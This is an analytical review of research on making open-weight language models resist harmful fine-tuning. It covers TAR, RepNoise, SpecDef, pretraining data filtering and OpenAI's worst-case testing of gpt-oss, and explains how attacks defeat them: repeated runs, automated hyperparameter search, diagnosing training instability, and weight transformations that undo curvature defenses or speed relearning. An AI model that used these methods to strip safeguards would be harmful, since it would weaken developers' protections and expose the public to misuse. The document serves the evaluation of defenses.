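Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original TAR paper. TAR's inventors had reported that two of the attacks recovered none of the restricted knowledge and that the third raised the score on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts at each attack scored above 60%, not far below the roughly 70% that Llama 3 scores without any defense. This outside re-test led the inventors to find the bug in their own tests.

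A little arithmetic shows why repetition is so effective. If a single run succeeds with probability q, and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n runs = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a defense stops four runs out of five, an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting through, and one who tries 20 times has a 99% chance. To keep the second attacker's chance below 5%, the defense would have to stop about 99.7% of individual runs. The attacker also has to recognize a success, which is easy because a few test questions will show whether the knowledge has come back.

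Repeated attempts are also cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At that price, 20 attempts would cost a few hundred dollars.

The original tests of TAR made this weakness hard to see because their main result was an average. Qi, Wei and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in the first version of the paper used the same data and basic approach with different settings. The two attacks that succeeded hardly affected the average.

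Qi, Wei and colleagues also replaced the inventors' training code with a widely used standard program. The attacks on both defenses became more consistent, and RepNoise gave no more protection than ordinary safety training. Someone who knew nothing about the defense would probably have used standard software, so the inventors' custom code had made their defenses look stronger than they would be against an ordinary user.

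### Letting the attack run longer

An attacker can also keep training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defenses in *A Few Steps Further* and found that each prepares the model for a limited attacker, for example one who changes the weights only slightly or stops after a short run. The developer must choose these limits before release, and the attacker can then exceed them. The paper cites an older guideline for testing machine learning defenses, that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

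To test beyond those limits, they applied six of the defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, to four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on the same harmful examples for three full passes in each of three training settings, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

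In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest was only 0.022. For Llama 3.1 in one of the three settings, the six defended models finished three passes between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so it made practically no difference which defense the developer had used, or whether there was one.

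Only one combination of model and defense held. It paired Zephyr-7B with VAA, a defense that concentrates on the safety examples the model handles worst, and its harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But even before any attack, the defended model answered only 42.5% of the general questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. VAA failed on another model, Qwen3, though the result would also frustrate an attacker. By the end of one run, harmfulness had risen to 0.241, but general ability had fallen from 45.5% to 25.5%, which is close to guessing.

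Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination of model, defense and setting only once. This hardly weakens their main finding, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defense can be broken. But it makes VAA's success on Zephyr less convincing, because RepNoise and TAR had also looked strong until someone ran the attacks several times.

### Searching through training settings

A fine-tuner whose first attempt fails can change the settings and try again, and a program can do this automatically. *TamperBench* tested what such a search achieves. Its team took 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters and nine kinds of attack. For every pairing of a model and an attack, a program ran 40 trials with different settings. The team then kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that met the condition

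MMLU-Pro score after the attack ≥ 0.9 × MMLU-Pro score before it

The condition excludes models that the attack has ruined. Without it, the trial that looked most harmful for Qwen3-8B would be one that cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Even with this condition, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. For undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, the most successful attack reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and the average over all the malicious attacks was between 0.82 and 0.85. The difference is small, so almost any kind of attack works once a program has tuned its settings.

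The search used no information about the safeguards. It needed a way to score each trial and enough computing power for 40 of them.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with special defenses, and the team used the weights that the defenses' inventors had released. Most of these defenses made little difference. CRL, for example, had a worst case of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, although it did reduce the damage from harmless fine-tuning. TAR did better and lowered the worst case by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap was due to formatting, because 22% of the TAR model's answers didn't give the letter of its choice, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%.

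TAR may be more resistant than the main figures suggest. When a second grader scored the answers, the TAR model's average harmfulness over the malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. In addition, StrongREJECT measures compliance with harmful requests, where TAR's inventors had reported only a small benefit. Their main claim was about hazardous knowledge, which this experiment did not test.

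The team also ran a smaller search, with 30 trials per attack, on two larger models. After the same kind of attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its eight-billion-parameter version, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version. After a different attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, about the same as the smaller model's 0.89. These results are preliminary and exclude the largest open-weight models, but they don't suggest that size alone protects a model.

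Developers of a defense may release only their best model, leaving others to test the method on other models. The team therefore rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models, using the original papers' recommended settings. On two of the models, four of the defenses left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two more defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to less than 10%, and these models still became harmful after an attack.

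Some of these failures may come from how the team reimplemented the methods rather than from the methods themselves. The team found that plain fine-tuning on the data it had used for CTRL did just as much damage as CTRL, so the data or the training settings probably caused it. T-Vaccine measured general ability only after further fine-tuning, so its model may not have been intended to perform well before that step.

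#### A search by the defender

Several of these defenses were designed for weaker attackers, so the team also tested them against a weaker attack, a short training run in which only a small share of the examples were harmful. This time the defender could search too, using a program that tried different defense settings and kept those that best withstood this attack. The attacker then ran a new search against the finished model.

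On Qwen3-8B, a tuned version of Booster cut harmfulness after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On one of the Llama models, it cut harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. On another, a version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also usually reduced the defenses' harm to general performance. For instance, Booster lowered one model's MMLU-Pro score by 14 percentage points before tuning and by 8 after.

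The result on Qwen3-8B is a real success, because it held up after the attacker searched again. It would matter to someone who fine-tunes a model on a large dataset without noticing a few harmful examples in it. But an attacker can choose the full-strength attack instead, and against that attack every version of the two defenses, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or higher.

#### Why one defense can look both strong and weak

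*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 attacks on versions of Llama 3 trained with eight methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Six of the attacks altered the model's weights or activations, and the best of these brought the WMDP biology score back to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods, compared with 71% for the undefended model. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were often enough to do this. With RepNoise, whose lead inventor was a co-author of the study, the score rose from 29% to 65%.

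TAR was the exception, at 36%. It was by far the most resistant method in this study, but Qi, Wei and colleagues had raised its score above 60% by repeating attacks that its inventors had already used. The two teams may not have attacked comparable models. The model in Che and colleagues' study scored only 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, while the one Qi, Wei and colleagues tested scored 5.3. Even so, a low score after a limited set of attacks may just mean that the testers stopped too early.

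### Diagnosing the defense

Qi, Wei and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. They found that the defense made training unstable in its first steps, and they adapted the attack to handle this. The adapted attack consistently recovered most of the knowledge. The professional crackers in the Aspire project learned from failed attempts in much the same way.

The episode shows that understanding a safeguard can help someone remove it, but not that understanding was necessary. The same team had already passed 60% with each of the three original attacks by running it up to five times. Diagnosis made an attack that had worked some of the time work every time, so the attacker needed a few fewer runs.

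The team's understanding was also fairly shallow. They found the clue in measurements of the training run that standard software can record, and they did not have to find out where in the network the knowledge lay. An automated search might have found the same adjustment without explaining why it helped.

Diagnosis would matter more if a defense made blind attempts fail almost every time. If only one run in 100,000 worked and each cost $20, an attacker would spend about $2 million on average, and it would be worth hiring an expert who could find the weakness. No defense that outsiders have re-tested comes close to this.

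The re-test also suggested that both defenses had hidden the hazardous knowledge rather than removed it, so an attacker did not have to supply it. After fine-tuning on harmless text alone, the TAR model recovered much of its score on the hazardous questions, which it could not have done if training had erased the knowledge. RepNoise largely failed after fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples with no harmful content, although earlier researchers had put these examples together because they weaken refusals.

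An early version of the TAR model still had much of its biology knowledge, which could be recovered without changing the weights. In the standard test format, it scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, no better than guessing. When Qi, Wei and colleagues changed the format slightly and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, it scored above 45%. TAR's inventors had meanwhile found many biology texts in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. They removed these texts and released a second version, which did not have this weakness.

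### The cost in general ability

The second version had trouble with harmless biology instead. When Qi, Wei and colleagues asked it 100 simple questions, such as "What is microbiology?", it often answered with nonsense. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for another language model to predict. The undefended model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, compared with 16.4 for the TAR model's.

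The damage extended well beyond biology. The table compares Llama 3 with both versions of TAR before any attack. The last two rows show how often the models complied with harmful requests, so lower is better there.

| Test | No defense | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
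| MATH (competition math) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The TAR paper had reported a drop of about ten points on MMLU, which some developers might accept. But on GSM8K the model has to write out a solution instead of picking an option, and if it lapses into nonsense partway through, it will get the answer wrong. A model that solves fewer than 5% of grade-school math problems is hardly usable as a general assistant.

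The increase in harmful answers is just as much of a problem for a developer. TAR's training was supposed to restrict access to knowledge of biological weapons, but it also weakened the refusals that Llama 3 already had. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of the effects of its earlier safety training, as models do after ordinary fine-tuning.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a measure that counts safety and usefulness together. They fine-tune a model on hazardous material and pause every 100 steps to calculate

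score = (1 − accuracy on hazardous questions) × accuracy on general questions

The final result combines the scores for safety and general ability over the whole attack. It multiplies the two, so a high safety score can't make up for very low ability. The model with TAR came last of 11, with a very high safety score of 0.917 but a general ability score of only 0.144.

The high safety score is a sign of damage. It implies that the model answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. A model that lacked the knowledge would get about 25% right by guessing among the four options, for a safety score of about 0.75. The TAR model probably often failed to give a valid answer, which the measure counts as safe.

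The other defenses in this comparison did not have notable scores either. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended model. The two models were different releases of Llama, and each test used only 100 questions, so this small difference means little. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special protection against fine-tuning, had the highest score, 0.358.

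Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field. Methods that withstand several rounds of fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's knowledge and fluency. The difficulty is making a model resist harmful fine-tuning while keeping it capable. A network with random weights would also resist it, but would be useless. A heavily damaged model also offers little protection when the undamaged original is already public, as Llama 3 is, because attackers can download the original instead.

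### Claimed and confirmed resistance

Casper and colleagues found a gap between inventors' claims of tamper resistance (thousands of examples or more) and the results of outside tests (several hundred steps). The gap is smaller than it looks because each step usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples per batch, 300 steps would process 9,600 examples, which is within the range inventors claim.

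TAR's inventors first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but Qi, Wei and colleagues broke the defense with runs of 1,000 steps. For RepNoise, the claim and the re-test covered the same attacks, and the results differed because of the random order of the examples, not the amount of training.

All of this can happen when inventors act in good faith. Qi, Wei and colleagues could reproduce the original results, and both groups of inventors helped them check their work. An inventor who tests a few dozen attacks and sees most of them fail has some reason to believe the defense works. But the inventor has to anticipate everything an attacker might try, including running the same attack again, and has usually spent more time building the defense than trying to break it.

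In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that such defenses may still make some attacks harder and may improve in later versions. They recommend that developers of a defense repeat every attack with different random orders and design attacks specifically against it. A developer who did this would at least know how many blind attempts the safeguard can withstand.

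A defense that passed such tests could still fail against an attacker who does not fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remained brittle against tampering that involves no training and takes less compute.

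## Whether slowing fine-tuning or leaving knowledge out gives lasting resistance

Although TAR and similar defenses failed, two approaches might still produce a safeguard that lasts after a model's release. A developer could change the weights so that fine-tuning becomes extremely slow or ruins the model. Or the developer could keep hazardous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removed every safeguard would find none of it. Both approaches have some experimental support, but teams led by Domenic Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, have reported results against each.

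### Why curvature limits the speed of training

Gradient descent can only move as fast as the curvature of the loss allows, meaning how sharply the loss bends. Suppose a model has a single weight w, whose best value is 0, and the loss

loss = c × w × w / 2

where c is the curvature. The slope is c × w, so each step gives

new w = w × (1 − learning rate × c)

With a learning rate of 0.5 and a curvature of 1, each step halves the error. With a curvature of 10, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, so training diverges. If the optimum is zero, a weight that starts at 1 moves to −4, then 16, then −64.

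The fine-tuner can respond by lowering the learning rate to 0.05, so that the error halves with each step again. This solves the problem in a model with one weight. With more weights, the learning rate must be low enough for the steepest direction, which slows progress in all the others. If a second weight has a curvature of only 1, its error shrinks by 5% per step at the lower learning rate and takes about 14 steps to halve. If the first weight had a curvature of 10,000, the same remedy would require a learning rate of 0.00005, and the second weight's error would take about 14,000 steps to halve.

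Better training methods reduce this effect but don't remove it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from a classical result about losses shaped like a bowl. The best method that uses only gradients needs roughly

steps ≈ distance × √(2 × curvature / permitted error)

where the distance is how far the weights start from their best values. Making the curvature 100 times larger therefore makes training about ten times longer.

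A defender could in principle increase the distance to a good solution instead, but a trained model already starts close to one for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push it away have not worked. Another idea is to leave the weights at a point where the loss is high but every small change makes it higher. Such points are rare in large networks and very hard to find, so curvature is the remaining option.

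### Spectral deformation

A program can multiply its input by 3 directly, or it can multiply by 0.001 and then by 3,000. The results are the same, but the second version is much more sensitive to change. For an input of 1, adding 0.001 to the small factor doubles the output from 3 to 6. If the program instead multiplied by 1 and then by 3, adding 0.001 to the first factor would change the output only to 3.003.

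Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, makes a similar change to a network. Each layer contains matrices, grids of weights that stretch the activations more in some directions than in others. SpecDef picks a few matrices, multiplies their strongest stretches by a large number, and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay the same but the curvature rises. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. Rosati and colleagues also tested a language model's general ability and found that its scores changed by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

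They applied SpecDef to a version of Llama 3.1 that had unlearned hazardous biology, then fine-tuned it at five learning rates. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged within 20 steps, and the model never relearned the material. They count a ruined model as a success for the defender, as Henderson and colleagues did with self-destructing models. Three training methods that adjust to the curvature of the loss also failed once the multiplier was large enough.

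The multiplier has to suit the model and the safeguard. On gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 1,000 did not stop relearning, but 10,000 did. Protecting Llama 3.1's refusals was harder, since some runs did not collapse at 10,000 and it took a million to make them all collapse.

The mathematical guarantee covers what Rosati and colleagues call the safety regime, in which nobody is trying to defeat the defense, as opposed to the security regime, in which a motivated attacker adapts to it. Even in the safety regime, SpecDef has a serious drawback: it blocks fine-tuning on any data. A school that tried to fine-tune the model into a tutor would not accidentally remove the safeguards, because the fine-tuning itself would fail. Rosati and several co-authors have since worked on controlling curvature only for particular kinds of data.

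### How quickly earlier defenses gave way

In the same study, Rosati and colleagues measured how long earlier defenses delay relearning. They fine-tuned each defended model until it scored 60% on the WMDP biology questions or reached 510 steps. The table gives averages over three runs for the lowest and highest learning rates they tried with each model. ELM, RMU, NPO and gradient difference are unlearning methods. All the models are versions of Llama 3.1 except the last, which O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered text.

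| Defense | Score before fine-tuning | Steps to 60%, lowest learning rate | Steps to 60%, highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | More than 510 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | More than 510 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | More than 510 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | More than 510 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | More than 510 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | More than 510 | 126 |

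At the lowest learning rate, the model defended with TAR still scored only 30.7% after 510 steps, but at the highest it reached 60% in 66 steps. A researcher who tested only the lowest rate would have thought the defense almost unbreakable. An attacker would find the higher rate by blind search.

The undefended model scored 48.2% here, whereas versions of Llama 3 scored about 70% in the studies by Tamirisa, Qi and their colleagues, so the scores are not comparable between studies. The comparison within the table is still useful. At the highest learning rate, the filtered model took about twice as long as the TAR model. However, Rosati and colleagues tried only two learning rates on the filtered model, because its unfiltered counterpart barely learns at lower ones.

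### The limit on slowing an informed attacker

Rosati and colleagues went on to prove a limit on their own method and on the wider class it belongs to. Under common assumptions about how networks are built, a defense can raise the curvature without bound, while leaving the outputs alone, only by working through the weight matrices. An attacker who knows this can undo the effect at a cost that grows linearly with model size. If the largest stretch in the defended model is M, then an attacker willing to train a model about k times as large can reduce it to

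M^(1/k)

When M is one million, doubling the model's size reduces the stretch to 1,000, tripling it reduces the stretch to 100, and making it six times as large reduces the stretch to 10. The defender can increase M with almost no effort, but the model size the attacker needs to reach a given stretch grows only with the logarithm of M.

They measured the attack's overhead on a small model with 360 million parameters, whose refusals disappeared within ten steps of fine-tuning without a defense. After SpecDef had treated all of its layers, restoring fast training required a model about four times as large for a multiplier of 100,000, six times for one million and ten times for ten million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. SpecDef itself had already more than doubled the model's size, and honest users would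 also have to run this larger model. On Llama 3.1, the team had enough computing power to test the attack on only one treated layer, so the overhead of unlocking a large, fully treated model is still an extrapolation.

Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of ordinary fine-tuning steps cost tens of dollars, so a tenfold increase would still leave the attack affordable for a hobbyist. For a very large model, the extra memory required could exclude people with little hardware, but not a company or a government.

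SpecDef still comes closer to a software lock than any defense that outsiders have broken so far. An attacker who knows nothing about it can change the learning rate, the data or the number of steps and get a ruined model each time. Rosati and colleagues also tried several obvious fixes, which destroyed the model immediately. To break SpecDef, an attacker has to know that curvature is the obstacle and how to overcome it. Qi, Wei and colleagues had also diagnosed TAR, but blindly repeating the attack had already worked against it.

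However, the attacker's knowledge is easier to reuse than a software cracker's. A cracker who finds one game's license check learns little about where the next game keeps its own, but the limit theorem covers a whole class of defenses. The theorem and the experiments are public, so a later attacker can read the diagnosis instead of working it out. Rosati and colleagues concede that they did not try to hide SpecDef from someone who inspects the weights. A defense of this kind can stop only attackers who don't understand it, and a single attacker who does can publish an unlocked copy for everyone else.

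### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from ever learning about biological threats. They had a language model compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then used a simple program to search all the training text for these terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks.

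The stricter of the two filters discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it sent the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to distinguish hazardous text from ordinary biology, and removed only 5.0% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power, but it does nothing for models that already exist.

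The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On hazardous biology, they scored at about chance when they could not see the answer options side by side. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

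Harmless fine-tuning did not weaken the safeguard either. Training the filtered models on encyclopedia articles did not increase their knowledge of biological threats. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. For a school or business that wants to customize a model, filtering therefore protects against accidents better than SpecDef, because it leaves fine-tuning possible.

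A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the filtered models each question with the abstract containing its answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together. Someone who has the right document can also read it without a model, so the harm depends on how much the model's explanation adds.

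The team also trained models on biology texts that another AI had rewritten to be wrong, hoping to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. The false texts may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice tests.

Filtering also seems to work better for some safeguards than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text. Insulting people or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text, so a developer can't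 get lasting refusals by deleting rude or dangerous documents.

Casper, who helped lead the project, described it afterwards as a proof of concept. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters, none had the usual training to follow instructions, and the team stopped once the model trained on unfiltered data scored 50% on WMDP biology. It may be considerably harder to filter the much larger datasets used to train leading models without missing hazardous documents or discarding too many useful ones.

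### What the attacker has to supply

Filtering training data aims to make a model something like a trial version of software that lacks the code for the paid features. Someone who cracks the trial version can make it run forever, but can get the missing features only by writing them or copying them from elsewhere. Refusals are like a license check on a program that already contains all its features.

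To add the knowledge by fine-tuning, the attacker has to find texts on the subject, judge which are correct and turn them into training data. This requires expertise in biology, or at least access to a good collection of documents, but the attacker doesn't need to study the safeguard.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier, because someone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can almost certainly run several thousand at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get. They infer from the cost of making the WMDP benchmark that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data, though they say nobody yet understands how the quality of such data affects the result. Their experiment does not test this barrier, because they already had the data.

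In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing alone for one of O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs would now cost about $50. Their own experiments used models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters that process protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins and hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

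This is a poor result for filtering in biology, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data as well as to the models. The cost of recovery rose with model size, and they think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but it was far too low to be one at the sizes they tested. They trained each model only once and measured how well it predicts properties of proteins, which is only indirect evidence of whether it could help someone do harm.

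### How fast a model can learn what it never knew

The case for filtering assumes that a model without some piece of knowledge will be slow to acquire it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that this does not follow. Their simplest counterexample is a model that receives a number x, either −1 or 1, and outputs a × x. The right answer is x itself. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it always outputs 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

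loss = (a − 1)² / 2

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. With a learning rate of 1, a single step takes a to 1, and the model is right every time. It contained none of the answer, but it was built in such a way that the answer was one step away.

A real model has usually learned a lot that is closely related to the missing subject. If it has learned ordinary biology, chemistry and how to read a paper, it may need only a little more training to learn something hazardous, even if the filter worked perfectly. How much training it needs also depends on how its weights encode what it has learned, as with the program that multiplies by 3.

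Rosati and colleagues tested this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They changed the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, which required no data or training, and then fine-tuned it on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. They also made the same type of change to the unfiltered model, this time to slow its fine-tuning. The table gives averages over three runs. Training accuracy is measured on the fine-tuning questions, and held-out accuracy on 100 other questions.

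| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Steps to 60% training accuracy (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The change closed the gap in training accuracy between the filtered model and the unfiltered one. The slowed model was trained on all the hazardous text, yet it took longer to reach 60% than the model trained on none of it, so a test that only counts steps could rank the slowed model as more resistant. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights happen to represent the model.

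That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The model was fine-tuned on one pass through 1,172 quiz questions with their answers, while O'Brien and colleagues had trained on scientific texts and tested with questions chosen to prevent guessing. Training accuracy can rise because a model memorizes answers or gets better at multiple-choice tests. On the held-out questions, the unchanged filtered model scored about the same as always picking the longest answer would.

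The held-out results are more relevant to whether the model learned any biology, and on those the filtered model still trailed by six points after the change. With only three runs and 100 questions, the real difference could easily be larger or close to zero. Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to these runs and this number of steps, and say that filtering can still be useful, but they rule out a guarantee that rests only on the absence of information.

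O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Their paper says that tests like theirs cannot establish the worst case and that other attacks would probably work better. The newer study also leaves their argument about data largely intact, because its attack had more than a thousand expert-written questions and answers to learn from. An attacker who wants a working weapon would need much better material than question-and-answer sets.

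Unlike the attack on SpecDef, this one does not require diagnosing a particular defense. An attacker can make the same type of change to any model with the usual design, filtered or not, without knowing what the filter removed. This takes more understanding of neural networks than ordinary fine-tuning does, but a program could try such changes automatically, as it tries learning rates, and keep whichever makes the model learn fastest.

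#### Suppressing a subject during training

A developer who has collected hazardous documents in order to remove them from the training text can also train the model to predict them poorly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

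| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression barely affected how well the model predicted general text. The model got somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject that the developer would want to keep. Suppression's advantage over the other methods grew with model size, which is encouraging because most defenses have so far been tested only on models much smaller than the ones that matter.

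Two million tokens is still very little, about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training and less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. The advantage also depended on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed model scored about the same as the token-filtered one. They let the attacker choose the best learning rate, which makes the test stronger than many earlier ones. But they did not test changes to the weights like those in *Deep Ignorance*, and the factor of 20 might not hold under such changes.

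### Losing refusals and gaining dangerous ability

Removing a model's refusals won't give it an ability it lacks. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how far the model's abilities were separate from its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with strong technical skills, OpenAI's own training methods and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. They assumed this attacker could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch.

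Rewarding the model for complying during further training easily brought its refusal rate close to zero, and the model did as well as before on a difficult science test. The team then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking by giving it additional training in each field and access to a web browser.

Part of the apparent gain in biology came from removing refusals. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, and after training it scored higher than human experts. But it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for this. In OpenAI's tests, the trained model was slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one measure and worse on the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found the two models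 about equal on average.

The original model had never refused the hacking test problems, so there were no refusals to remove. The additional training improved its results on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, it completed no attacks without hints, before or after the training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which a little more training on hacking did not fix.

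OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in the model's training text by about half. This seems to have made no substantial difference, since the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. The comparison is rough, as the two models differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that getting the effect reported in *Deep Ignorance* requires removing nearly all of the relevant text, because a model can learn the same facts from the half that remains.

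OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, and the team acknowledges that a better-equipped attacker might have got more dangerous capability out of the model. They did not, for example, try to train it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Their judgment that the release added little risk applied to 2025, and both gpt-oss and o3 are now far behind the best models. They warned that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's threshold for high risk, which in biology means giving novices real help in creating known threats. Such a model would already have the dangerous ability on release, so an attacker would only have to remove the refusals.
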